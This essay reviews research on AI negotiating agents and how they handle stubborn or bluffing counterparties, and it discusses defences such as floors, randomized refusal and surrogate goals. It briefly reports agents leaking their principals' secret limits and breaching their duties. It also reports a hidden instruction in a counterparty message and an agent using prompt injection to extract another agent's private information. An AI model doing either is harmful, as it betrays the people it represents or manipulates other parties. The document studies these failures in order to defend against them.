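All 13 models did worse as the negotiations got harder. Zhang and colleagues ranked the negotiations by difficulty, based mostly on how narrow the zone of agreement was, with some weight on time pressure and the opponent's attitude. From the easiest fifth of negotiations to the hardest, Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus fell from 78% to 45%, and GLM-5.1's fell from 79% to 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, only fifth overall, held up best and won 51% in the hardest fifth. So a model's average score is a poor guide to how it would do against a difficult opponent.

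### When a final offer is a bluff

Liu's test of consumer agents comes closer to pitting them against a hardliner, because one of its counterparties says it won't move. In one scenario, a patient called Ethan has a hospital bill of $5,450. His agent may settle for $2,650 or less, must ask him about anything between that and $3,600, and must never go higher. It also knows private facts about him, including an inheritance that he has forbidden it to mention. The counterparty follows fixed rules. It concedes part of the way to its current limit each time the agent rejects an offer, and it accepts any proposal within that limit. Relevant evidence, such as an itemised bill with a duplicated charge, makes it willing to go further.

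In each of the 252 situations, the counterparty tries seven approaches, one of which is simply cooperative. An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches an acceptable deal when one exists and makes no deal when none does. It must also keep to the limit, ask permission where required and reveal nothing confidential. The 17 models' success rates ranged from 6% to 75%, while a simple program written for comparison achieved 92%.

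An institution that stonewalls calls its offer final, says there is no one to appeal to, and ignores evidence until the agent asks for a supervisor, which always works. A private individual who stonewalls gives in after two firm refusals. Both are bluffing, and an agent that persists will get a better offer.

Stonewalling reduced average faithful success from 38% to 29%. The share of negotiations in which an agent broke a duty rose by only 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. The other 6 points must be deals that the agents should have reached but didn't, because any deal beyond the limit counts as a breach. So stonewalling mostly led the models to miss deals, which is the opposite of what an agreement-seeking agent would do.

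Some models' scores fell much more than others'. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 59% to 23%, and it asked for a supervisor in only 30% of the cases where an institution stonewalled. Gemma-4-E4B asked in 74% of those cases and didn't fall at all. But Granite-4.2-30B asked in 69% and still fell from 46% to 29%, so appealing when stonewalled wasn't always enough to prevent a drop. The best model overall, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, fell from 82% to 56%.

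In lowballing, the counterparty starts with a poor offer and improves it slowly, without claiming that any offer is final. This did a different kind of damage, as agents more often gave away something they should have protected, such as their principal's limit. Faithful success fell by 7 points, and breaches rose by 6.

False deadlines and invented rules hardly affected breaches of duty and made no measurable difference to faithful success. Faithful success was 37% when the counterparty said its offer was about to expire but kept improving it. An instruction to the agent hidden in the counterparty's message cut faithful success by 12 points, more than stonewalling did.

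These results come from open-weight models with their reasoning switched off or set low, and Liu breaks down faithful success by tactic but not surplus. Overall, the best of the 17 models won 32% of the surplus available to a faithful agent, compared with 70% for the comparison program. The models would have missed much of the surplus even with a cooperative counterparty.

The counterparty held firm once an agent had revealed its limit. In one negotiation over an internet bill, an agent asked for a $165 credit but added that its client would complain to the regulator if she got less than $145, and the deal closed at $145.

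To measure how revealing its limit affects an agent, Liu secretly added a sentence stating the limit to the first message of two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. The comparison covered negotiations that reached a deal both with and without the added sentence, and where the agent hadn't revealed its limit by itself. The agent's share of the surplus fell by 30 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, usually leaving it with almost nothing. Deal rates also fell, by 18 and 11 percentage points. An agent strongly inclined to agree would have accepted its bare minimum more readily.

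### Does refusing to move pay?

A counterparty that gains from being rigid in one negotiation may lose other deals because of it, so rigidity should be judged by its average result across negotiations. Two of the studies included simple programs that conceded little or nothing, and both programs did badly.

In TERMS-Bench, a program that gave up only 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer won 27% of the surplus. A program that gave up 30% each time won 39%, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 69%. The slow program reached a deal in 92% of the negotiations where one was possible, but it kept only 30% of the surplus in those deals, so it can't have been holding out for a large share. A hardliner who insisted on 80% of the surplus and closed equally often would win about 74%. The slow program's poor result is therefore weak evidence of how a buyer would do by naming an ambitious price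 and sticking to it.

Liu's stubborn program, which was more extreme, never conceded anything, and the counterparty walked away in 97% of the negotiations. It achieved faithful success in 13%, mostly where no deal was possible and leaving was correct. Schelling warned of such breakdowns when he wrote about committing to more than the other side can concede. From the fifth turn, the counterparty left after two consecutive proposals far beyond its limit, but it immediately accepted any proposal within that limit. A hardliner who guessed the limit correctly and demanded slightly less would have won nearly everything.

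Whoever programs an opponent largely decides how well firmness will work against it. In Zhang and colleagues' program, a conciliatory opponent becomes more likely to accept an offer after the agent stands firm, and an aggressive one becomes less likely to. These are reasonable guesses about people, but a test built on them can't show whether people behave that way.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament between language models, the most successful model, o3, was tough but flexible. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of the remaining distance to its minimum each round. At exactly that rate, a seller with a minimum of $100 would ask for $304, then $192, then $141. This strategy won o3 77% of the surplus in the deals it closed, and it closed 96% of the possible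 deals.

Gemini-2.5-Pro conceded more slowly than any other seller. It won 73% of the surplus in the deals it closed, but it closed only 92% of its negotiations, the lowest rate of the five sellers. If failed negotiations count as zero, it won 67% of the surplus and o3 won 74%, while the other three sellers won between 46% and 55%. Firmness therefore won more than ordinary bargaining, but less than o3's approach of opening high and conceding quickly. With only five models, which differed in many other ways, nobody can be sure that these habits caused the results.

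Hard bargaining looks worse when several parties do it. In the main version of Sarker and colleagues' game, two of the four honest parties had instructions to aim for more than their minimum and to concede only when nothing better seemed likely. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the model, these two rejected 72% of the proposals that met their minimum, and with Grok-4.1-Fast they rejected 81%. Fewer than half of the games ended in agreement, although every game contained a deal that the four honest parties could have passed without the saboteur. One agent, offered a package worth 77 points to it, argued that it could hold out for one worth 92.

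Both versions of the game included at least one hard bargainer, so there is no baseline without them. When the Grok agents received scores for how trustworthy each party had been, with advice on how to use them, the hard bargainers rejected 3 to 9 percentage points fewer of these acceptable proposals. Agreement rose by 9 to 23 percentage points, and in the best conditions the honest parties' average surplus rose by 28% to 45%. The surplus figures are averages across all four honest parties, so an individual hard bargainer may still have gained from its stubbornness while the group lost.

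Some evidence also comes from two Anthropic pilots that Liu cites, Project Deal and Project Swap, in which AI agents made real trades on behalf of employees. Model quality affected the prices, and in Project Deal the people the agents represented didn't notice the difference. A principal who can't tell that her agent is being outbargained has no reason to replace it, so an opponent that finds an agent that concedes easily may be able to exploit it for a long time.

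### A commitment that the agent can check

None of these four studies gave the opponent a commitment that the agent could verify. The adversarial opponents in TERMS-Bench could always concede, the stonewallers were bluffing, and o3 could change its price. In Schelling's argument, the buyer wins because the seller can see that the buyer cannot pay more. These experiments show how models respond to tough bargaining and tough talk, but not how they respond to a commitment they can verify.

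A direct test based on the house sale would use a scripted negotiator for the buyer who offers $16,400 and never raises it. In half of the negotiations, the selling agent would get proof that the offer cannot rise, such as a signed authorisation capped at that amount from a buyer who cannot be reached until after the sale. In the other half, it would have only the negotiator's word.

With proof that the buyer is committed, a seller who cares only about the terms should accept, because a $400 gain is better than nothing. Without it, she might think that holding out gives her an even chance of getting $18,000 or losing the buyer. Holding out is worth $1,000 on average in that case, so she should refuse the $16,400. An agent with an agreement bonus of b would here compare $400 + b with $1,000 + 0.5b, and accept if b were above $1,200. A model that accepts with proof and refuses without it is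 responding to the commitment. One that accepts either way may be too eager to close, or may assign too low a probability to the buyer giving in, so the experimenters would also have to ask it for that probability.

A few offers at $15,900 would show whether the agent also goes below its minimum. The experimenters could then repeat the test with different instructions, for example telling some agents to get the best price and others to make sure the house sells. If the second group accepted the unproven $16,400 much more often, the buyer's advantage would come from the owner's wording.

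## Policies that resist hardliners and still close good deals

The owner of the house can decide in advance how her agent will treat a buyer who won't move. Some are bluffing and others can't pay more, so a policy that is hard on the bluffers will also lose some sales to honest buyers. Suppose a buyer offers $17,200 and says it is his final offer. If the house is worth $20,000 to him, he is asking for $2,800 of the $4,000 surplus, or 70%, and leaving her $1,200. She thinks an even split, at $18,000, would be fair.

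### A floor that the agent cannot override

The simplest policy is to write the seller's reservation value into the software as a minimum price. With a floor of $16,000, the agent can't sell for $15,000, even if it strongly favors agreement or gets the arithmetic wrong. But it can still accept $17,200 or $16,100, so a buyer who knows the floor can offer slightly above it and take nearly the whole surplus.

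Even this much protection requires someone to build the limit into code. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed participants about their prices and negotiating style, but their answers shaped only each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation.

The owner could raise the floor to $18,000. That wins her half of the surplus if the buyer knows about it and can pay. But if buyers' valuations are spread evenly from $16,000 to $20,000, half of the buyers value the house at less than $18,000, and she loses those sales. She also loses the sale if the buyer has committed to a lower price, as in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where two agents lock in demands for 50% and 70% of the same resource.

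A high floor is more convincing if it rests on a reason. Schelling found it hard to imagine a firm commitment to a wage of $2.07½ an hour, since a slightly different figure would do about as well. A union that commits itself to a principle, such as cost-of-living increases, is in a stronger position, because giving way would discredit the principle too. The owner could announce in the listing that she sells at the average of two independent valuations. If they average $17,940, the agent can defend that figure better than one it picked itself. But she is also bound by the principle if the average is $16,500.

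### Acting before the buyer commits

In Schelling's view, the best defence against a threat is to do the thing it is meant to prevent before anyone makes the threat. If an owner expects one buyer to threaten her for selling to someone else, she should sign with the other person first, because the threat can't deter a deal she has already signed.

If she can't act yet, she can commit herself to acting, or arrange for somebody else to bear the risk. For example, she could pay a dealer $100 to promise to buy the house for $17,500 if the sale falls through. Once the buyer sees that contract, he knows he can't frighten her into taking $17,200 by threatening to leave.

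A principal can also take away her agent's power to concede. Schelling mentioned lorries with a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm or the lock, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once it was recorded. Students had no reason to pressure instructors who couldn't change their grades.

A threat works only if it reaches its target, so an agent can protect itself by being unreachable. A racketeer can't sell protection to someone who is never at home. Schelling suggested a law, which he called "perhaps impractical", that would confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for ransom. An AI agent could approximate this by accepting bids only through a form with a box for the price and no room for messages. The buyer couldn't then announce that he was leaving or show a contract that bound him. The form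 should let him revise his bid, because a limit of one bid per person would make every bid a final offer and give him the commitment he wanted.

An agent that can't receive threats also misses useful information. Schelling distinguished dividing the gains from a bargain from finding new ones, as when an insurer discovers that a client would rather have cash than a repaired car. Similarly, a home buyer might pay $500 more to move in a month early, but the agent wouldn't learn this from a form with a single box for the price.

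All of these defences have to be in place before the buyer commits himself, because afterwards they only lose the sale. So the agent should show its disbelief early, for instance by stating in the listing that it treats every "final" offer as an ordinary one. Genuine obstinacy is more convincing than an act but riskier, because if the buyer commits himself anyway, a genuinely obstinate agent gets nothing, while one that was only acting can still take the $1,200.

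Schelling also noted that police forces rotate officers or pair them at random, which protects officers from threats as well as bribes. Rotating copies of one AI model wouldn't help in the same way, because a buyer who has found what works on one copy can use it on the next.

### Refusing some of the time

An agent can also accept greedy offers often enough to save many deals, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by being greedy. The idea grew out of AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which imagines two programs that play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's code. Each scores 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One program offers a deal in which it alone defects once, which would give it 14 and the other 9.

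A program that accepts nine because it is better than eight will receive the same offer from everyone who reads its code. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. If a fair deal would give the other side 12, the program should refuse a deal that gives it 11 and the other side 13. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because the other side then gains nothing by being unfair.

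Negotiating only over a house's price allows no deals of this kind unless somebody wastes money, because every dollar the seller loses goes to the buyer. In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong proposed that each side should get what the other considers its fair share. The buyer would then pay the seller $17,200 and give $800 to a charity that neither of them cares about, which leaves him with $2,000 and her with $1,200. Another commenter objected that this buyer does just as well by being greedy as by being fair, so he has no reason not to be greedy. He would have to give away slightly more than $800 for fairness to be the better choice.

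Random refusal has the same effect without the charity. *Ultimatum game*, a page on Arbital, sets out a version that Yudkowsky had suggested privately. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who takes any offer will receive low ones, but one who rejects everything below $5 will get nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks $4.99 is fair. The responder should therefore accept a low offer with a probability that leaves the proposer expecting slightly less than they would get by offering $5. If the responder accepts $4 about 83% of the time, the proposer, who would keep $6, expects $4.98.

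If an even split is fair and the other side demands a share s that is more than half, the agent accepts with a probability just under 0.5/s. The buyer who demands 70% of the surplus on the house should therefore succeed just under 0.5/0.7 of the time. If the agent accepts 71% of the time, the buyer gains $1,988 on average, less than the $2,000 he could have had for certain by offering $18,000. If he offers $16,400, which leaves the seller 10% of the surplus, the agent accepts just under 56% of the time.

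The seller loses from this too. At $17,200 she gains $852 on average instead of $1,200, because 29% of the sales fail. If the buyer really can't go higher, she can recover that average loss of $348 only from other buyers who know the rule and offer more because of it. *Ultimatum game* assumes that both players know each other's algorithms, which is far from true of a house buyer and an AI agent today. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* suggests treating the refusals as a way to build a reputation for following a known rule. That is more realistic for a model that bargains thousands of times than for one owner selling one house.

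The agent's refusal also has to be final. If the buyer can return with the same $17,200 and the agent draws again, his chance of success rises to 92% after two attempts and 98% after three. An agreement-seeking agent will tend to draw again, and the owner, who has just lost $1,200, will want it to. So the draw should happen in code, once for each buyer.

The agent also needs to know how much the buyer gains, which is a harder problem. Suppose the house is worth only $18,400 to him. Then a price of $17,200 splits the $2,400 surplus evenly, but an agent that assumes the house is worth $20,000 to him will refuse this fair offer 29% of the time. The agent could ask him what the house is worth, but every hardliner has a reason to answer $18,400.

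Honest people can also disagree about fairness. A buyer might think that the seller should pay for an old roof and that $17,600 is therefore fair. The agent would turn him away 17% of the time, destroying $667 of surplus on average even though neither side was trying to exploit the other. But always refusing would destroy the full $4,000 surplus, and always accepting would teach buyers to use such arguments to get lower prices. *Ultimatum game* concedes that nobody has derived the rule from basic principles. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2013, after Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste and remove the incentive to lie about preferences. *Cooperative Oracles* later extended the idea to games in which each player has its own set of outcomes that it considers fair.

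Yudkowsky added that the agent must account for the other side's alternatives. If an identical house next door has an agent who follows the same 71% rule, the buyer can make the low offer on both houses. At least one agent will accept 92% of the time, so the buyer can expect about $2,560, compared with $2,000 from a fair offer. To make the low offer worse for the buyer than a fair one, each agent would have to accept it less than 47% of the time.

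Agents that always say yes create a similar problem by making bargaining harder for neighbouring owners. *Ultimatum game* calls such agents doves. If most responders accept $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, a proposer expects $4.90 from offering it and would rather offer $5. But if more than one responder in 14 is a dove that accepts 90% of the time, and the proposer can't identify the doves, offering $3 becomes the better choice. In the housing market, if a fifth of selling agents always accepted $17,200, the others would have to cut their acceptance rate from 71% to 64% to keep the offer unprofitable. If more than 71% always accepted it, the offer would be profitable even if all the others refused.

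People already refuse low offers more often than the rule requires. In one set of results, responders dividing $10 accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer who offered $3 would have earned $3.15 on average, compared with $4.80 for offering $5. An AI agent that accepts anything above its floor removes this incentive to offer more.

### Refusing every threat

A stricter policy is never to give in to a threat. If everyone knows that the agent won't give in, threatening it is a waste of effort. The agent loses out when the other side doesn't know this, doesn't believe it or has already committed itself.

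Suppose the buyer has agreed to pay $18,000 but, just before signing, demands $800 off and threatens to file a groundless complaint with the planning office. The complaint would cost him $500 and the owner $3,000, and the sale will go ahead either way. An agent that always gives in loses her $800 each time, and every buyer who hears about it will try the same thing. An agent that never gives in loses her $3,000 with buyers who carry out the threat and nothing with those who are deterred, so refusing is the better policy if fewer than about 27% of buyers carry it out.

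She could also apply the randomised rule here, which would spare her some of the complaints. The buyer gains $800 if the agent gives in and loses $500 if it doesn't, so he loses money on average if the agent gives in less than 38% of the time. But the agent can't work out a safe rate without knowing what the complaint costs the buyer, and if it has no idea, flat refusal is the more cautious choice.

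It is much less clear whether "$17,200 or I'm leaving" is a threat. Under Schelling's test, it is a threat if the buyer would rather pay $18,000 than leave, and only a warning if he has another house lined up at $17,200. Under a different test, it is a threat if carrying it out would leave the seller worse off than if the buyer had never appeared. The planning complaint meets that condition, but walking away doesn't, because she still has her house. An agent that uses the second test will refuse the blackmail but has no defence against the ordinary hardliner. An agent that uses Schelling's test has to guess at the buyer's private alternatives, and each wrong guess either loses a sale or rewards a bluff.

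*Ultimatum game* suggests that how to respond to an inflexible party depends on where the inflexibility came from. Nobody should refuse to harvest a field because it "offers" an unfair amount of grain. But if somebody designed a robot to reject anything below $9 out of $10, a proposer should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, because otherwise everyone will build such robots. By this reasoning, an agent should accept $17,200 from a buyer whose bank won't lend him more, but sometimes refuse it from a buyer who chose that limit as a tactic.

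People seem to distinguish between limits a proposer chooses and limits imposed on the proposer. Responders are far more likely to accept $2 when they know that the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. But a hardliner can disguise a chosen limit as an imposed one. Schelling's buying agent, whose directors can't meet for months, looks like someone constrained by a strict bank, although the directors may have picked $16,000 for that purpose.

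### Surrogate goals

An agent that refuses threats leaves its owner exposed to harm if someone carries one out. A surrogate goal is meant to prevent that harm. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which describes the surrogate as a "honeypot" that draws threats away from what the agent's owner values.

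Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) illustrate surrogate goals with an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business of her rival, Bob, unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as being as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

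The owner of the house could instruct her agent to treat the buyer burning $500 as just as bad as the planning complaint. Suppose the agent gives in to either threat half the time. The original threat then costs her $1,900 on average, because she is equally likely to lose $800 or $3,000. The surrogate threat, to burn the $500, costs her only $400 on average, because she loses nothing when the agent refuses. The buyer might still threaten the complaint, since with either threat he wins $800 half the time and spends $500 the other half. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but that changes its behaviour towards people who have never heard of the surrogate.

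To test whether a language model could adopt such a goal, the researchers had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would have cost it. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending $100 to bake pineapple pizzas. The researchers usually sampled 20 answers per scenario. A method succeeded if the model gave in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

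They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught the model to answer the surrogate threat as it would have answered the ordinary one.
- Scaffolding, meaning code that calls the model several times, split the task into three steps. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version.
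- A variant of the scaffolding used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The scaffolding gave each step a fresh context, so in the last step the model's input contained only what looked like an ordinary threat. If the input had shown that the threat was a surrogate, the model might have refused more often, because refusing a surrogate threat has no bad consequences.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, money might burn but nobody was using that as a threat, so the agent should have acted as before. Its behaviour shifted by about 1–5% with the three-step method, about 9% with fine-tuning, and more than 10% with the simple prompt when the model answered without reasoning first.

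The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, so the ranking may not hold for current systems. They also had to adjust the models' starting behaviour because some seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the test trivial. Until prompted not to, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, which is a more basic problem than lacking a surrogate goal.

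A surrogate goal also depends on the other side believing that the agent has it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that outsiders mostly judge what an agent cares about by what it does. A good surrogate goal should never make the agent waste effort on preventing money from burning, so outsiders will see no sign that it cares. Keeping side effects small, as the three-step method does, helps the owner but makes the goal harder to demonstrate. Baumann hopes developers can make the goals of advanced AI systems visible in some other way.

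The surrogate can also fail when the buyer has private information. If his brother is a planning lawyer, the complaint may cost him $100 instead of $500, and he will prefer it to burning $500. The agent could get him to use the surrogate by giving in to threats to burn smaller sums, but then it would be easier to exploit.

A surrogate goal also leaves the agent as ready to give in as it was before. Oesterheld and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the other side loses nothing and has no reason to object. But if an owner's agent concedes too easily, the buyer still gets his $800 just as often. A surrogate goal also does little against a plain walk-away threat, because the harm threatened is the lost sale itself.

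### Rival offers, proof and permission

Some defences need no theory of fairness. For example, the agent can look for another buyer before it answers a final offer. Say the $17,200 offer stays open for a week, and a week of advertising costs $100 and has an even chance of finding someone who will pay $17,600. Searching then earns the owner an extra $100 on average. She may gain more if the first buyer hears about the search, because he can no longer expect her to give in just because he looks stubborn.

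If the buyer says his offer ends tonight, the agent can ask for evidence. Suppose half of such deadlines are real, 80% of buyers with a real deadline can prove it, and no bluffer can produce convincing evidence. If a buyer produces nothing, the chance that his deadline is real is then only 17%. A convincing letter is now easy to fake, so the agent should confirm the deadline with the bank rather than rely on an attachment.

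The agent can also refer the decision to its principal. Anthropic is weighing how often agents should do so, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the Financial Times. The company wants its agents to be suspicious of other agents but not paranoid. It has also explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) adds that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while still respecting the other side.

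Referral protects the owner from an overly eager agent, but it can undo the other policies. If the code randomly selects a refusal and the agent then asks the owner whether she would accept $1,200 anyway, she will say yes. Buyers who expect this will treat the refusal as a delay. For random refusal to deter anyone, she has to let those refusals stand and use referral only for requests the rule doesn't cover, such as moving in early.

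The owner can also keep secrets from the agent. 凤凰网 describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one negotiation, an agent tried to extract the other's private information by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a message. An agent can't reveal a minimum price it has never seen, so the owner could keep the figure in a separate program that only answers yes or no when the agent wants to accept an offer.

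Telling an agent to be tough seems to help a little. In an Anthropic experiment in September 2026, employees gave their agents ranked lists of books and sent them to trade with one another. Agents instructed to be hard and unsparing did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents took books lower on their lists so that every participant would get one. An employee might be happy with that in a book swap among colleagues, but probably not when selling a house.

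### The policies on one house

The table shows what the owner gains compared with keeping the house. One buyer won't go above $17,200, whatever the agent does. The other could pay up to $20,000, knows the agent's policy and makes the offer that earns him the most. If he only has to beat a floor or a rival offer, he offers $100 more.

| Policy | Buyer fixed at $17,200 | Buyer who knows the policy |
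|---|---|---|
| Accept anything above $16,000 | $1,200 | $100 |
| The same, but refuse threats of damage or add a surrogate goal | $1,200 | $100 |
| Commit publicly to $18,000 before talks start | $0 | $2,000 |
| Refuse at random below $18,000 | $852 | $2,000 |
| Hold a rival offer of $17,600 and accept anything better | $1,600 | $1,700 |
| Hold the rival offer and refuse at random below $18,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |

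Refusing to give in to threats of damage makes no difference here, and neither does adopting surrogate goals, because neither buyer threatens to do more than leave. Without a rival offer, the best policy depends on the mix of buyers. Random refusal beats accepting everything if more than about 15% of buyers know the policy and respond to it. For a public commitment to $18,000 to beat accepting everything, that share must be above about 39%.

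Random refusal does better than the public commitment with the buyer who can't pay more and equally well with the informed buyer, but it leaves less room for error. The informed buyer loses only $12 on average by offering $17,200 instead of $18,000, so he will make the low offer if he slightly overestimates its chance of being accepted. Under the public commitment, the low offer would cost him the whole $2,000. The owner can make the low offer less attractive by accepting $17,200 only 60% of the time. It would then cost the informed buyer $320 on average, but her average gain from the buyer who can't pay more would fall to $720.

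Refusing costs the seller much less when she has a rival offer. If a buyer offers $17,700, under the rule the agent accepts just under 87% of the time. When it refuses, she sells to the other buyer for $17,600 and gets only $100 less. Because the loss is so small, her refusal is easier to believe. She can also refuse more often than the rule requires, which gives the informed buyer a clearer reason to offer $18,000.
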